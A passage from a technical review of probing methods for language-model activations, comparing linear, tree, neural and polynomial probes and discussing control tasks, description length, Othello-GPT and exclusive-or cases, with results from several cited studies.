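A slight imbalance can break the tie. With 25 examples at each corner and five more at (0, 0), the first split has a gain of 0.10 when λ is 1. The next splits have gains above 20, because each separates the classes completely. The failure therefore matters little when there are only two coordinates. In a real activation, hundreds of irrelevant coordinates also have small gains by chance. If 768 coordinates are equally noisy and only two matter, the chance that the first split uses one of those two is about 1 in 384. Using random subsets of examples or coordinates varies the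 choice from tree to tree, but doesn't make the right choice much more likely.

A linear probe can predict exclusive-or labels when the model has already combined the two properties. For example, the model may have a third direction that is active only when both properties are present. The four corners then no longer lie in a plane, and the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃, where x₃ is the value along the third direction, equals the correct label, 0 or 1, in every case.

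The second pattern can occur along a single direction. Suppose the activations lie at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with the positive examples at −1 and 1. The sign could encode some other property, while closeness to zero encodes the one being probed. Both class means are 0, so a linear probe fails again, but squaring the value separates the classes perfectly.

XGBoost easily separates the classes here if the direction is a coordinate. With ten examples at each point and λ = 1, a first split at −1.5 has a gain of about 5, and a later split at 1.5 completes the separation. The classes are again hard to separate if the direction is spread evenly over many coordinates. They then have the same mean on every coordinate and differ only slightly in spread, by an amount proportional to 1/d. In the earlier example of a spread-out direction, the shift in the mean was already hard to detect, and it was proportional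 to 1/√d.

### Small neural networks

The usual alternative to trees is a network with one hidden layer. For two classes, it computes

s = v₁a₁ + … + v_m a_m + b, where a_j = max(0, u_j·h + c_j)

and σ turns the score s into a probability. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the whole activation h, so a direction spread over thousands of coordinates costs no more than any other. For several classes, the network computes one such score per class and applies softmax.

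Two hidden units are enough for each of the patterns above. For exclusive-or, the score max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners. For closeness to zero, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals the distance from zero, so a negative weight on this sum gives higher scores to points nearer zero.

Training uses the same error as a logistic probe, p − y. The gradient for v_j is (p − y)a_j. The gradient for u_j is (p − y)v_j h if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. If every weight and constant started at zero, all these gradients would be zero and the hidden units would never learn, so the weights have to start at small random values. Different starting values can lead to different probes with different scores, so a network probe should be trained several times and its scores averaged. A penalised logistic probe doesn't need this because it has only one best solution.

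A network can also represent any linear score, since max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s. With enough training, it should therefore fit the training examples at least as well as a logistic probe, but it may do worse on new ones. For Gemma-2-9B's activations of 3,584 numbers, a network with 64 hidden units has 229,505 weights and constants, while a two-class logistic probe has 3,585. Both can exactly fit the labels of about 1,000 examples, but the network can do so in far more ways.

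### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared five kinds of probe on 113 two-class datasets, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. The tasks include predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They took the activation at the last token of each text and trained on 1,024 examples, or on all of them if the dataset was smaller. They scored the probes by AUC on held-out texts, with an average of 1,945 per dataset.

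Each method had ten settings to choose from:

| Probe | What the search varied |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Penalty strength, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ |
| PCA regression | Number of directions kept, up to 100, before an unpenalised logistic regression |
| Nearest neighbours | Number of neighbours, up to 100 |
| XGBoost | 50 to 250 trees; depth 2 to 5; learning rate 0.001 to 0.1; 70% to 100% of examples and coordinates per tree; two penalties from 0.001 to 10; minimum leaf weight 1 to 9 |
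| Neural network | 1 to 3 hidden layers; 16, 32 or 64 units in each; learning rate 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²; weight penalty 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |

Logistic regression had the highest test AUC more often than any other method at layer 20, the layer that worked best for these probes. This is the best available evidence that a logistic probe is a sensible default for two-class tasks with about a thousand examples. However, a count of wins does not measure margins, so a method that came a close second on every task would score zero.

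The hyperparameter search also favoured the simpler methods. Ten values are enough to tune a single penalty well, but XGBoost had eight settings, and the researchers tried only ten random combinations of them. The neural network had 225 possible combinations, assuming every hidden layer had the same width, so ten samples covered about 4% of them.

Some of the XGBoost settings were also rather restrictive for this task. Fifty trees of depth two contain at most 150 splits, so they can use at most 150 of the 3,584 coordinates. Even 250 trees of depth five have at most 7,750 splits, about two per coordinate. At a learning rate of 0.001, 250 trees can move a score by only about 0.5 from its starting value in a balanced dataset. The resulting low confidence doesn't directly lower AUC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. But because the gradients hardly change, the later trees mostly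 repeat the earlier ones.

The minimum leaf weight is a lower limit on H, the sum of the curvatures in a leaf, rather than on the number of examples. An example with a predicted probability of 0.5 contributes 0.25, so a minimum of 9 requires at least 36 examples in every leaf. If the probe is 95% confident about its examples, a leaf needs 190 of them. A high minimum prevents trees from isolating small groups, which reduces overfitting but can also hide a rare pattern.

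Kantamneni and colleagues recommend choosing the method with the best validation AUC for a new dataset, and only then computing its test AUC. When they had more than 128 examples, they held out a fifth for validation. With 1,024 examples, that leaves about 205 for validation, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.02 at an AUC of 0.9 if the classes are balanced. Two methods scored on the same examples share some of this error, but a difference of 0.005 is still weak grounds for preferring XGBoost or a network.

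Trying more methods can make the final probe worse. When the researchers added autoencoder probes to the five methods, an autoencoder probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The same could happen with any extra nonlinear probe that scores well on the validation data by chance. Choosing a probe by validation AUC also fails if the validation data are unreliable, so the researchers used logistic regression as their baseline for experiments with corrupted labels or shifted test data.

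The study also includes a probe that is nonlinear in a more economical way. Instead of bending the boundary at one token, it computes a weighted average over all tokens in the text:

s = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), with weights a_t = softmax(q·h_t) over the tokens

The vector q determines which tokens count, and v is used to predict the property from them, so the probe needs only two weights per coordinate. On 60 of the datasets, the researchers tested autoencoder probes that took each feature's highest value over all tokens. These outperformed the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, but on only 8.7% once the baselines could also pool tokens with q and v. The complicated probe's apparent advantage had come largely from using more tokens, so when a logistic probe does badly, it is worth checking the choice of token before adding hidden layers.

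### From linear to polynomial

A polynomial probe lets the experimenter add nonlinearity gradually. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary logistic probe, freeze its weights, and train a quadratic term to improve on it. They then freeze that term and add a cubic one, and so on up to degree 5. The degree-1 probe is exactly the logistic probe, so any gain from a later term is easy to measure.

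A full quadratic term would need 295,296 weights for a GPT-2 activation. Oldfield and colleagues use a cheaper form. The term of degree k is

Σ_r λ_r (u_r·h)^k

with 64 directions u_r, each with one coefficient λ_r. For GPT-2, this would be 49,216 weights per degree. One squared direction with a negative coefficient would solve the closeness-to-zero example, even if the direction were spread over every coordinate. One is also enough for exclusive-or, because (x₁ − x₂)² is 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners.

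The researchers trained these probes to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts, many written to evade safety filters. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. Each is an average over five random starts, at the layer with the best validation score.

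| Model | Linear, validation | Degree 5, validation | Linear, test | Network, test | Degree 5, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On the test set, the polynomial scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe, and it beat the network on all four models. These differences are small, and with about 1,700 test prompts, each score has a standard error of around 0.8 points if F1 behaves roughly like accuracy. Averaging over random starts does not reduce that error. The gains may be larger for particular kinds of harm, and Oldfield and colleagues report improvements of up to 10% on some categories for certain models.

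Every probe scores at least 9 points higher on the validation prompts than on the separate test set. The validation prompts are a random fifth of the original training set, so they closely resemble the prompts the probes were trained on. For Qwen3-30B, the nonlinear terms added 1.85 points on validation but almost nothing on the test set, so much of what they captured for that model seems to have been specific to the original training set.

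The probe can also stop at the linear score when that gives a confident probability, and compute the higher powers only for unclear cases. With a suitable threshold, this often matched the full polynomial's performance with slightly more computation than the linear probe, so most prompts evidently did not need a nonlinear probe.

### Language proficiency in unfamiliar texts

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) tests how well linear and nonlinear probes transfer to new data. The dataset contains 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay has a proficiency level on the European scale, from A1 (beginner) to C2, with C1 and C2 merged. The probes predict this level from the activations of seven embedding models, which turn text into vectors.

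The first test used held-out essays from the same nine corpora. For the second, the researchers withheld one whole corpus at a time and trained on the other eight. They scored predictions by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, with larger penalties for predictions further from the true level. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3, each at its best layer:

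| Probe | 0.6B, same corpora | 0.6B, new corpus | 4B, same corpora | 4B, new corpus | 8B, same corpora | 8B, new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.682 | 0.451 | 0.672 | 0.404 | 0.677 | 0.377 |
| Logistic | 0.660 | 0.407 | 0.703 | 0.497 | 0.728 | 0.447 |
| Network, regression | 0.698 | 0.435 | 0.720 | 0.464 | 0.726 | 0.512 |
| Network, classes | 0.704 | 0.391 | 0.734 | 0.468 | 0.740 | 0.473 |

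The network classifier beat the logistic probe at all three model sizes on familiar corpora, but only at the largest size on a new corpus. This suggests that part of its advantage on the familiar corpora came from their particular features, such as their topics and the way their raters assigned levels, rather than from nonlinearity in the representation of proficiency. In the Italian corpus, for instance, 96% of the essays are at A2 or B1, so a classifier that recognises Italian can narrow the level to those two and usually be right.

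The networks were also very large for the amount of data. Each had as many hidden units as the activation had dimensions, which for the 8B model means about 16.8 million weights trained on fewer than 5,000 essays. The logistic probes were at a disadvantage too, because their training on the two larger models often stopped before converging. The best layers were chosen after the results were known, which inflates the score of every probe in the table.

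The study's XGBoost model took only essay length, average sentence length and average word length as inputs, not activations. It used 300 trees of depth four to predict the level as a number, and scored 0.446 on familiar corpora and 0.336 on new ones. It is a valuable baseline for how well the level can be predicted without a language model, but it doesn't show how trees compare with other probes.

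Across all models, probes and layers, the average score on familiar corpora was 0.587, well above the baseline of three simple measures of length. On new corpora it was 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. For the 8B model, linear regression averaged 0.248 across layers on new corpora, worse than the baseline. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes gave a measure of proficiency that carried over reliably to new corpora.

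### When a better score changes nothing

In some experiments, a nonlinear probe raises the scores without changing the conclusion. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models written descriptions of someone turning on the spot in a room, such as "turn to the right by 270 degrees". After each turn, they probed for its direction, its angle and which of four ways the person was now facing. Linear probes identified the direction and angle with over 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states both.

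The direction the person is facing was harder to decode. Linear probes did better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, than on LLaMA2-7B. On Qwen, accuracy rose through the first 20 layers and fell in the last eight. In preliminary runs, neural-network probes scored higher on both models, but they still did better on Qwen, where accuracy rose and fell over the same layers. Yang and colleagues therefore used linear probes for their main results. They give no figures for the network probes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

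The improvement is also hard to interpret, because this target resembles the exclusive-or pattern. If every turn is either 0 or 180 degrees, the person faces backwards after two turns only if exactly one of them was 180 degrees. A linear probe cannot compute this from two separately encoded turns, but a neural network can. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from the probe computing the direction itself. The comparisons between models and between layers are more reliable, since both kinds of probe gave the same result.

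## Separating what the probe computes from what the representation holds

When a neural network probe predicts which way a person is facing from two separately encoded turns, the probe may do part of the computation. This is a concern with any flexible probe, because activations preserve so much of the text that the probe might learn to solve the task while relying little on the language model's own computation.

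### The argument from capacity

The argument rests on three premises.

1. Activations retain nearly all of the input. They are long lists of continuous numbers, and two different texts almost never produce exactly the same list, so in principle the text can be recovered from them.
2. A flexible enough probe can compute any function of the activations. Even a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough hidden units.
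3. The labels depend on the text. A linguist decides whether "love" is a noun or a verb by reading the sentence.

A large enough probe, with enough training data, could therefore learn the task from the activations of any model that preserves the text, including a model with random weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task.

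In practice, probes have limited units and training examples, and recovering a sentence from one activation may be very hard. The argument therefore shows that high accuracy is possible in principle even if the model has done nothing useful, but it doesn't show that this happened in any particular experiment.

### The case for the most accurate probe

The usual response is to keep probes simple. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. In their view, the natural purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the target T:

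I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's activations had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would give a correct but less informative bound of 3.11 bits. For estimating how much information is present, the probe with the lowest cross-entropy is always best, however complex it is.

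On this view, BERT's activations for a sentence contain no more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does, because processing cannot add information, as Alain and Bengio noted of image networks. If every sentence gets different activations, the amounts are equal, and the same would hold for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

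Their own measurements show why real probes are different. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine the word, so in theory they cannot contain less information about the label than the word's fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probes left more uncertainty about the label when they used BERT. The uncertainty in Turkish was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, even after training 50 networks for each estimate and keeping the best. They attribute such results to the finite training sets. The probes could not extract all the information, so the estimates partly reflect how hard it was to extract.

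The two sides ask different questions. An experimenter who wants to know whether an activation contains any trace of a property should use the best probe available. One who wants to know whether the model represents the property in an easily extracted form has to limit the probe, because ease of extraction depends on what is doing the extracting. Most probing papers are about ease of extraction, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that future work define it more rigorously.

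### Information that a given probe can use

One definition came out in the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic probes. The usable information that an activation X provides about a label Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of the family V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve while ignoring the activation. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed noise level, the difference is R² multiplied by the variance of the target, so R² measures usable information for this kind of probe.

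Decrypting a message creates usable information for a reader without the computing power to break the code, but it cannot create mutual information.

A layer of a language model can make information usable to a linear probe that could not use it before. In the exclusive-or pattern described earlier, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. A logistic probe gets 0 bits of usable information from the two separate properties, but gets the full bit once a later layer adds the direction that combines them. A neural-network probe could use the full bit at both layers, so its results would not show the change. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

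The definition of usable information assumes that the experimenter can find the best probe in the family V, and it ignores how many labelled examples that probe needs. If V contains networks of unlimited size, usable information is practically the same as mutual information, and the original problem returns.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take that into account. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The online code, which is the easier version to implement, has five steps.

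1. Sender and receiver agree on the type of probe, its random seed and its training procedure.
2. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
3. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with larger and larger blocks until the receiver has every label.

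The total number of bits is the description length. Suppose there are 1,000 two-class labels, and a probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.5 until it learns the rule and 0.99 afterwards. If it learns the rule from the first 100 labels, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or 113 bits. For a second probe that needs 500 labels, the total is 507 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the second has a longer description length because it needed more labels to learn the rule.

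The researchers applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model whose LSTM layers read text in both directions. For comparison, they kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized the weights of all later layers. The targets in this table are part of speech and phrase type, such as noun phrase.

| Measure | Word vectors only | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, accuracy | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
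| Part of speech, thousands of bits | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type, accuracy | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Phrase type, thousands of bits | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |

A random layer raises the probe's accuracy because it mixes in the vectors of neighbouring words, which the probe can then use. For part of speech, its gain over the word vectors is about two thirds of the trained layer's gain, compared with only about a sixth for phrase type. Much of the probe's success on part of speech therefore did not depend on trained layers.

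Description length is modestly more informative than accuracy in this table, although Voita and Titov present it as much more informative. The random layer accounts for 62% of the saving in bits for part of speech and 12% for phrase type, close to its share of the gain in accuracy. With either measure, most of what these results show about the trained layer comes from comparing it with word vectors as well as random weights.

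### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a more direct way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They also worked with ELMo, and used the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about 40,000 training sentences with 45 part-of-speech tags. To build a control task for part of speech:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with the same overall frequencies as the real tags.
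3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test data. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
4. Train the same type of probe, with the same settings, on the same activations and the new labels.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo could not have learned from its training that "dog" is an adverb. To predict that tag, the probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorize the tag assigned to it. It can do no better than chance on words that were not in the probe's training data.

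| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Logistic, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores only 0.1 points higher than the logistic probe on the real tags but 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its roughly 1.07 million weights, compared with 46,080 for the logistic probe, evidently let it memorise many words. Even the logistic probe memorises a lot, probably because a few common words make up much of any text.

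Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain network probes at the time, but it lowered this network's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points. A stronger weight penalty or less training data could also help.

A simple probe is not always the better choice, though. In finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the network with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, and a simpler probe that multiplies pairs of activations scored 89.0%. The network's selectivity was −0.7, so memorisation may explain some of the gain, but Hewitt and Liang think the simpler probe misses some real information about sentence structure.

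Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memory, which is part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and assigns the most common tag to new words. Knowing that "dog" is a noun also requires a kind of lookup, so a probe that is bad at lookup is not obviously a better instrument. They also note that a control task removes ambiguity by giving each word a single tag, whereas in real part-of-speech tagging "love" can be a noun or a verb.

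Selectivity can be negative when the real task depends on context and the control task depends only on the word. When Voita and Titov probed ELMo's word vectors with a network that had two hidden layers, it scored 96.3% on the control tags and 93.7% on the real ones. The vectors identify the word, which is enough to predict its control tag but not to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The real tags still had a shorter description length, 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the control tags, because random tags have to be learned word by word. Across ten network sizes, the real tags always had the shorter description length, although accuracy was higher on the control task in eight.

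### Selectivity in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* applied control tasks to its 25 models. It gave each distinct word form a random class and trained the same least-squares and network probes on these labels. The table shows the least-squares probe's selectivity for two models in English, with the implied control accuracy in brackets.

| Model and target | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
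| GPT-2 Small, inflection | 0.35 (0.59) | 0.54 (0.43) | 0.55 (0.36) |
| Llama-3-8B, inflection | 0.04 (0.87) | 0.48 (0.49) | 0.50 (0.47) |
| GPT-2 Small, lexeme | 0.10 (0.74) | 0.15 (0.52) | 0.12 (0.41) |
| Llama-3-8B, lexeme | −0.00 (0.87) | 0.15 (0.65) | 0.12 (0.63) |

At the start of Llama's network, a probe predicted inflection with 91% accuracy, but a control probe trained on a random label for each word reached 87%. The control probe could score that high on test data only if most of the test words also appeared in training, so the split did not keep the vocabularies separate. In the middle layers, the inflection probe's accuracy was higher and the control probe's was much lower, which is much stronger evidence that inflection is linearly decodable there.

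The least-squares probes were usually more selective than the networks, even where the networks were slightly more accurate. The researchers conclude that the networks' extra capacity mostly captured memorised or spurious patterns. Turkish was an exception, and for several groups of models the network was more selective, especially for lexemes.

The paper describes lexeme selectivity as close to zero despite high accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations. Most of its English values are between 0.1 and 0.18, which is low but not zero. The design would also produce low values even if a model represented lexemes perfectly. In the real task, "walk", "walks" and "walked" share a class, while in the control task each gets its own random class. Otherwise both tasks involve mapping word forms to classes, and they are identical for a lexeme that occurs in only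 one form. Testing on word forms that were absent from training, as suggested earlier, would be more informative.

### What a control task leaves open

A probe can have high selectivity even when it computes the property itself. For example, a small network with two hidden units can compute the exclusive-or of two properties that the language model encodes only separately. Its selectivity would be high because it could not memorise random tags for thousands of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

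Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same logistic probe scored 75.7% on control tags with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, 71.2% with ELMo's first trained layer, and 65.2% with its second. Selectivity was highest for the second layer, although its accuracy on the real tags was 0.6 points lower than the first layer's. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on a representation of part of speech. But selectivity rises when word identity is harder to read, whether or not part of speech is any clearer, so selectivity alone cannot show which layer represents part of speech better.

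*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that gets the label from the language model through a prompt instead of from a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. This gave it the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's contribution, because a representation can make even a random task easier to learn.

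A control task also tests only for the shortcut built into it. Assigning random tags to words doesn't test whether a probe exploits word order, topic or length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the method. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when the researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.

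The researchers therefore used two controls. One gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between activations and labels. Selectivity, measured by AUC against the second control, was positive for all 50 probes in the main results, so the probes were detecting something besides position. Mean selectivity was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

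Some targets also need this kind of redesign because every test example is a new text. If each text gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on the control task, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The random labels have to follow something that recurs in the test data, such as a word, a topic or a position.

### Othello-GPT

A network trained on the board game Othello later became the best-known case in which the choice between linear and nonlinear probes mattered. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT on game records, each a list of squares in the order they were played. The records did not include the board state or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

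In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the error rates, with ranges over the eight layers:

| Weights of the GPT | Logistic probe | Network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
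| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The logistic probes did better than this baseline, but they did hardly better on a trained GPT than on a random one. The network probes did far better, and the researchers concluded that the board representation was fundamentally nonlinear.

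Linear probes later reached the 99% accuracy mentioned earlier, when researchers labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Those labels suit a network that predicts legal moves, because the rules are the same for both colours and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

The original labels made finding a disc's colour an exclusive-or problem. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Only the network probe can combine the two properties, but a logistic probe can still identify occupied squares, because occupancy depends only on which moves appear in the list. A probe that identified every empty square correctly but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that hold discs, or about 23.5% of all squares. The logistic probes' error rates were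 all close to this.

The network probe had therefore found information about the board in the trained model's activations. If it had been working out the board from the list of moves by itself, it should also have done well on the random GPT, which preserves some information about the moves, but its error there stayed above 25%. The researchers also changed the activations and saw the predicted moves change to match, which is evidence about whether the model uses the board information.

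But the labels gave each piece's colour, while the model represented its ownership, so the conclusion about nonlinearity was wrong. The GPT had already computed all the flips, which was the hard part, and the probe added only a small step to convert ownership into colour. When a linear probe scores poorly and a nonlinear one scores well, that is a reason to look for a better target before concluding that the representation is nonlinear.

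### When linear probes recover exclusive-or

A linear probe cannot compute exclusive-or from two clean coordinates. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model, recovered the exclusive-or of pairs of properties that the model seemed to have no reason to combine. Interpretability researchers debated whether the probes' success proved that the model had computed the exclusive-or itself.

A linear probe can score 75% on the exclusive-or of two features even if the representation doesn't encode it, because "at least one of the two" gives the same answer as exclusive-or in three of the four combinations. In one attempted replication on a different model, probes scored above 90% on the name at the start of a product review and on the review's sentiment, but at most 75% on the exclusive-or of the two. That score doesn't exceed the baseline, so it is no evidence that the representation encodes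 the exclusive-or.

A probe may score well above 75% because the model computes many combinations of properties in early layers in case they are useful in later layers. Interference could also explain such scores. The model may represent one property slightly differently when another is present, for instance because the same attention heads carry both, and even a tiny shift can serve as the combined direction described earlier. If a coordinate c equals 0.1 when properties a and b are both present and 0 otherwise, a + b − 20c equals the exclusive-or exactly.

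With only one such coordinate, a little noise would make the score unreliable. If the noise in c has a standard deviation of 0.1, multiplying by 20 raises it to 2 in the score. But an activation has thousands of coordinates. If 400 of them have the same small shift and independent noise, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the score to 0.1, which is small enough for a cutoff of 0.5 to separate the classes almost perfectly. A linear probe can therefore succeed even if the shift is useless to the model.

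This matters for ordinary probes too. Suppose a truth probe is trained only on statements about geography. In that data, "true" and "true or geographical, but not both" are exact opposites, so the probe may partly learn the second property with its sign reversed. On statements about other topics, that part of the probe pushes its output toward the wrong label.

Some participants replied that models probably represent accidental combinations less strongly than properties they need, so a probe will mostly find the needed properties. This is plausible, and it would explain why many linear probes transfer to new topics. Varying the topic in the training data is still safer.

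### Checks in order

It makes sense to begin with the checks that could explain away the result most simply.

The experimenter trains the same probe on a **random-weight model** with the same architecture. If the scores are similar, the probe gives no evidence that training produced the information. Randomising every weight, as for Othello-GPT, tests the whole model, while keeping the trained word vectors, as with ELMo, isolates the contribution of the later layers. This check is essential for token position, because probes can read position from an untrained transformer.

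An input-only baseline gives the probe a simple description of the input, such as the word, its position or the sentence length, instead of the activation. In the English part-of-speech data, Pimentel and colleagues found that the word alone reduced uncertainty about its part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.64. FastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 and BERT's activations to 0.23. Most of the reduction achieved with BERT was therefore possible without context.

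Random control labels should be assigned according to the feature that the probe seems most likely to use as a shortcut, and several random draws are better than one. In a small dataset, the train-test split can also produce misleading results. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true, and the training set happens to include all five true ones and three false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will misclassify the two remaining statements, which are both false. Accuracy clearly below 50% on a balanced two-class task often indicates this problem, and a larger dataset or a fresh test sample should remove it.

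The last check is to plot a learning curve by retraining the probe on 1%, 10% and 100% of the data, for both the real and the control labels. Hewitt and Liang did this with 400, about 4,000 and 39,832 sentences. For part of speech, smaller training sets increased selectivity and reduced accuracy only slightly, as one would expect if the probe was learning a general rule. For grammatical dependencies, accuracy on the real task also fell considerably. If accuracy rises slowly as data is added, the probe may be doing much of the computation, or the task may be complicated, so the curve should be compared with that of a random-weight model on the same labels.

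## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can outperform a random-weight model, an input-only baseline and a control task and still read a property that has no effect on the model's output. The property may be left over from the input, or it may correlate with another property that the model does use. Changing the activations can test whether the property affects the output, but the results can also be misleading.

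### Decodable but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models on a task for which a property was useless, then probed the models for it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and trained comparison models on the same number of ordinary pairs.

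The probe, a network with 200 hidden units, then had to tell past from present or singular from plural in new sentences. The words that give the answer away never appeared in both its training and its test data. These are its accuracies on a model that averages LSTM states, where guessing would score 50%:

| Training data and starting word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
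| Property varies, pretrained vectors | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Property constant, pretrained vectors | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Property varies, random vectors | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Property constant, random vectors | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless for the task changed the probe's accuracy by less than one point. Starting from random word vectors lowered it by 10 to 20 points, which means that much of the information came from the text used to train the word vectors. The property still varied somewhat in the "constant" datasets, because the automatic labels used to build them agreed with the probe's labels only about 88% of the time, but a few exceptions are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

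The researchers also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a and b, where one string follows from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information irrelevant to its task.

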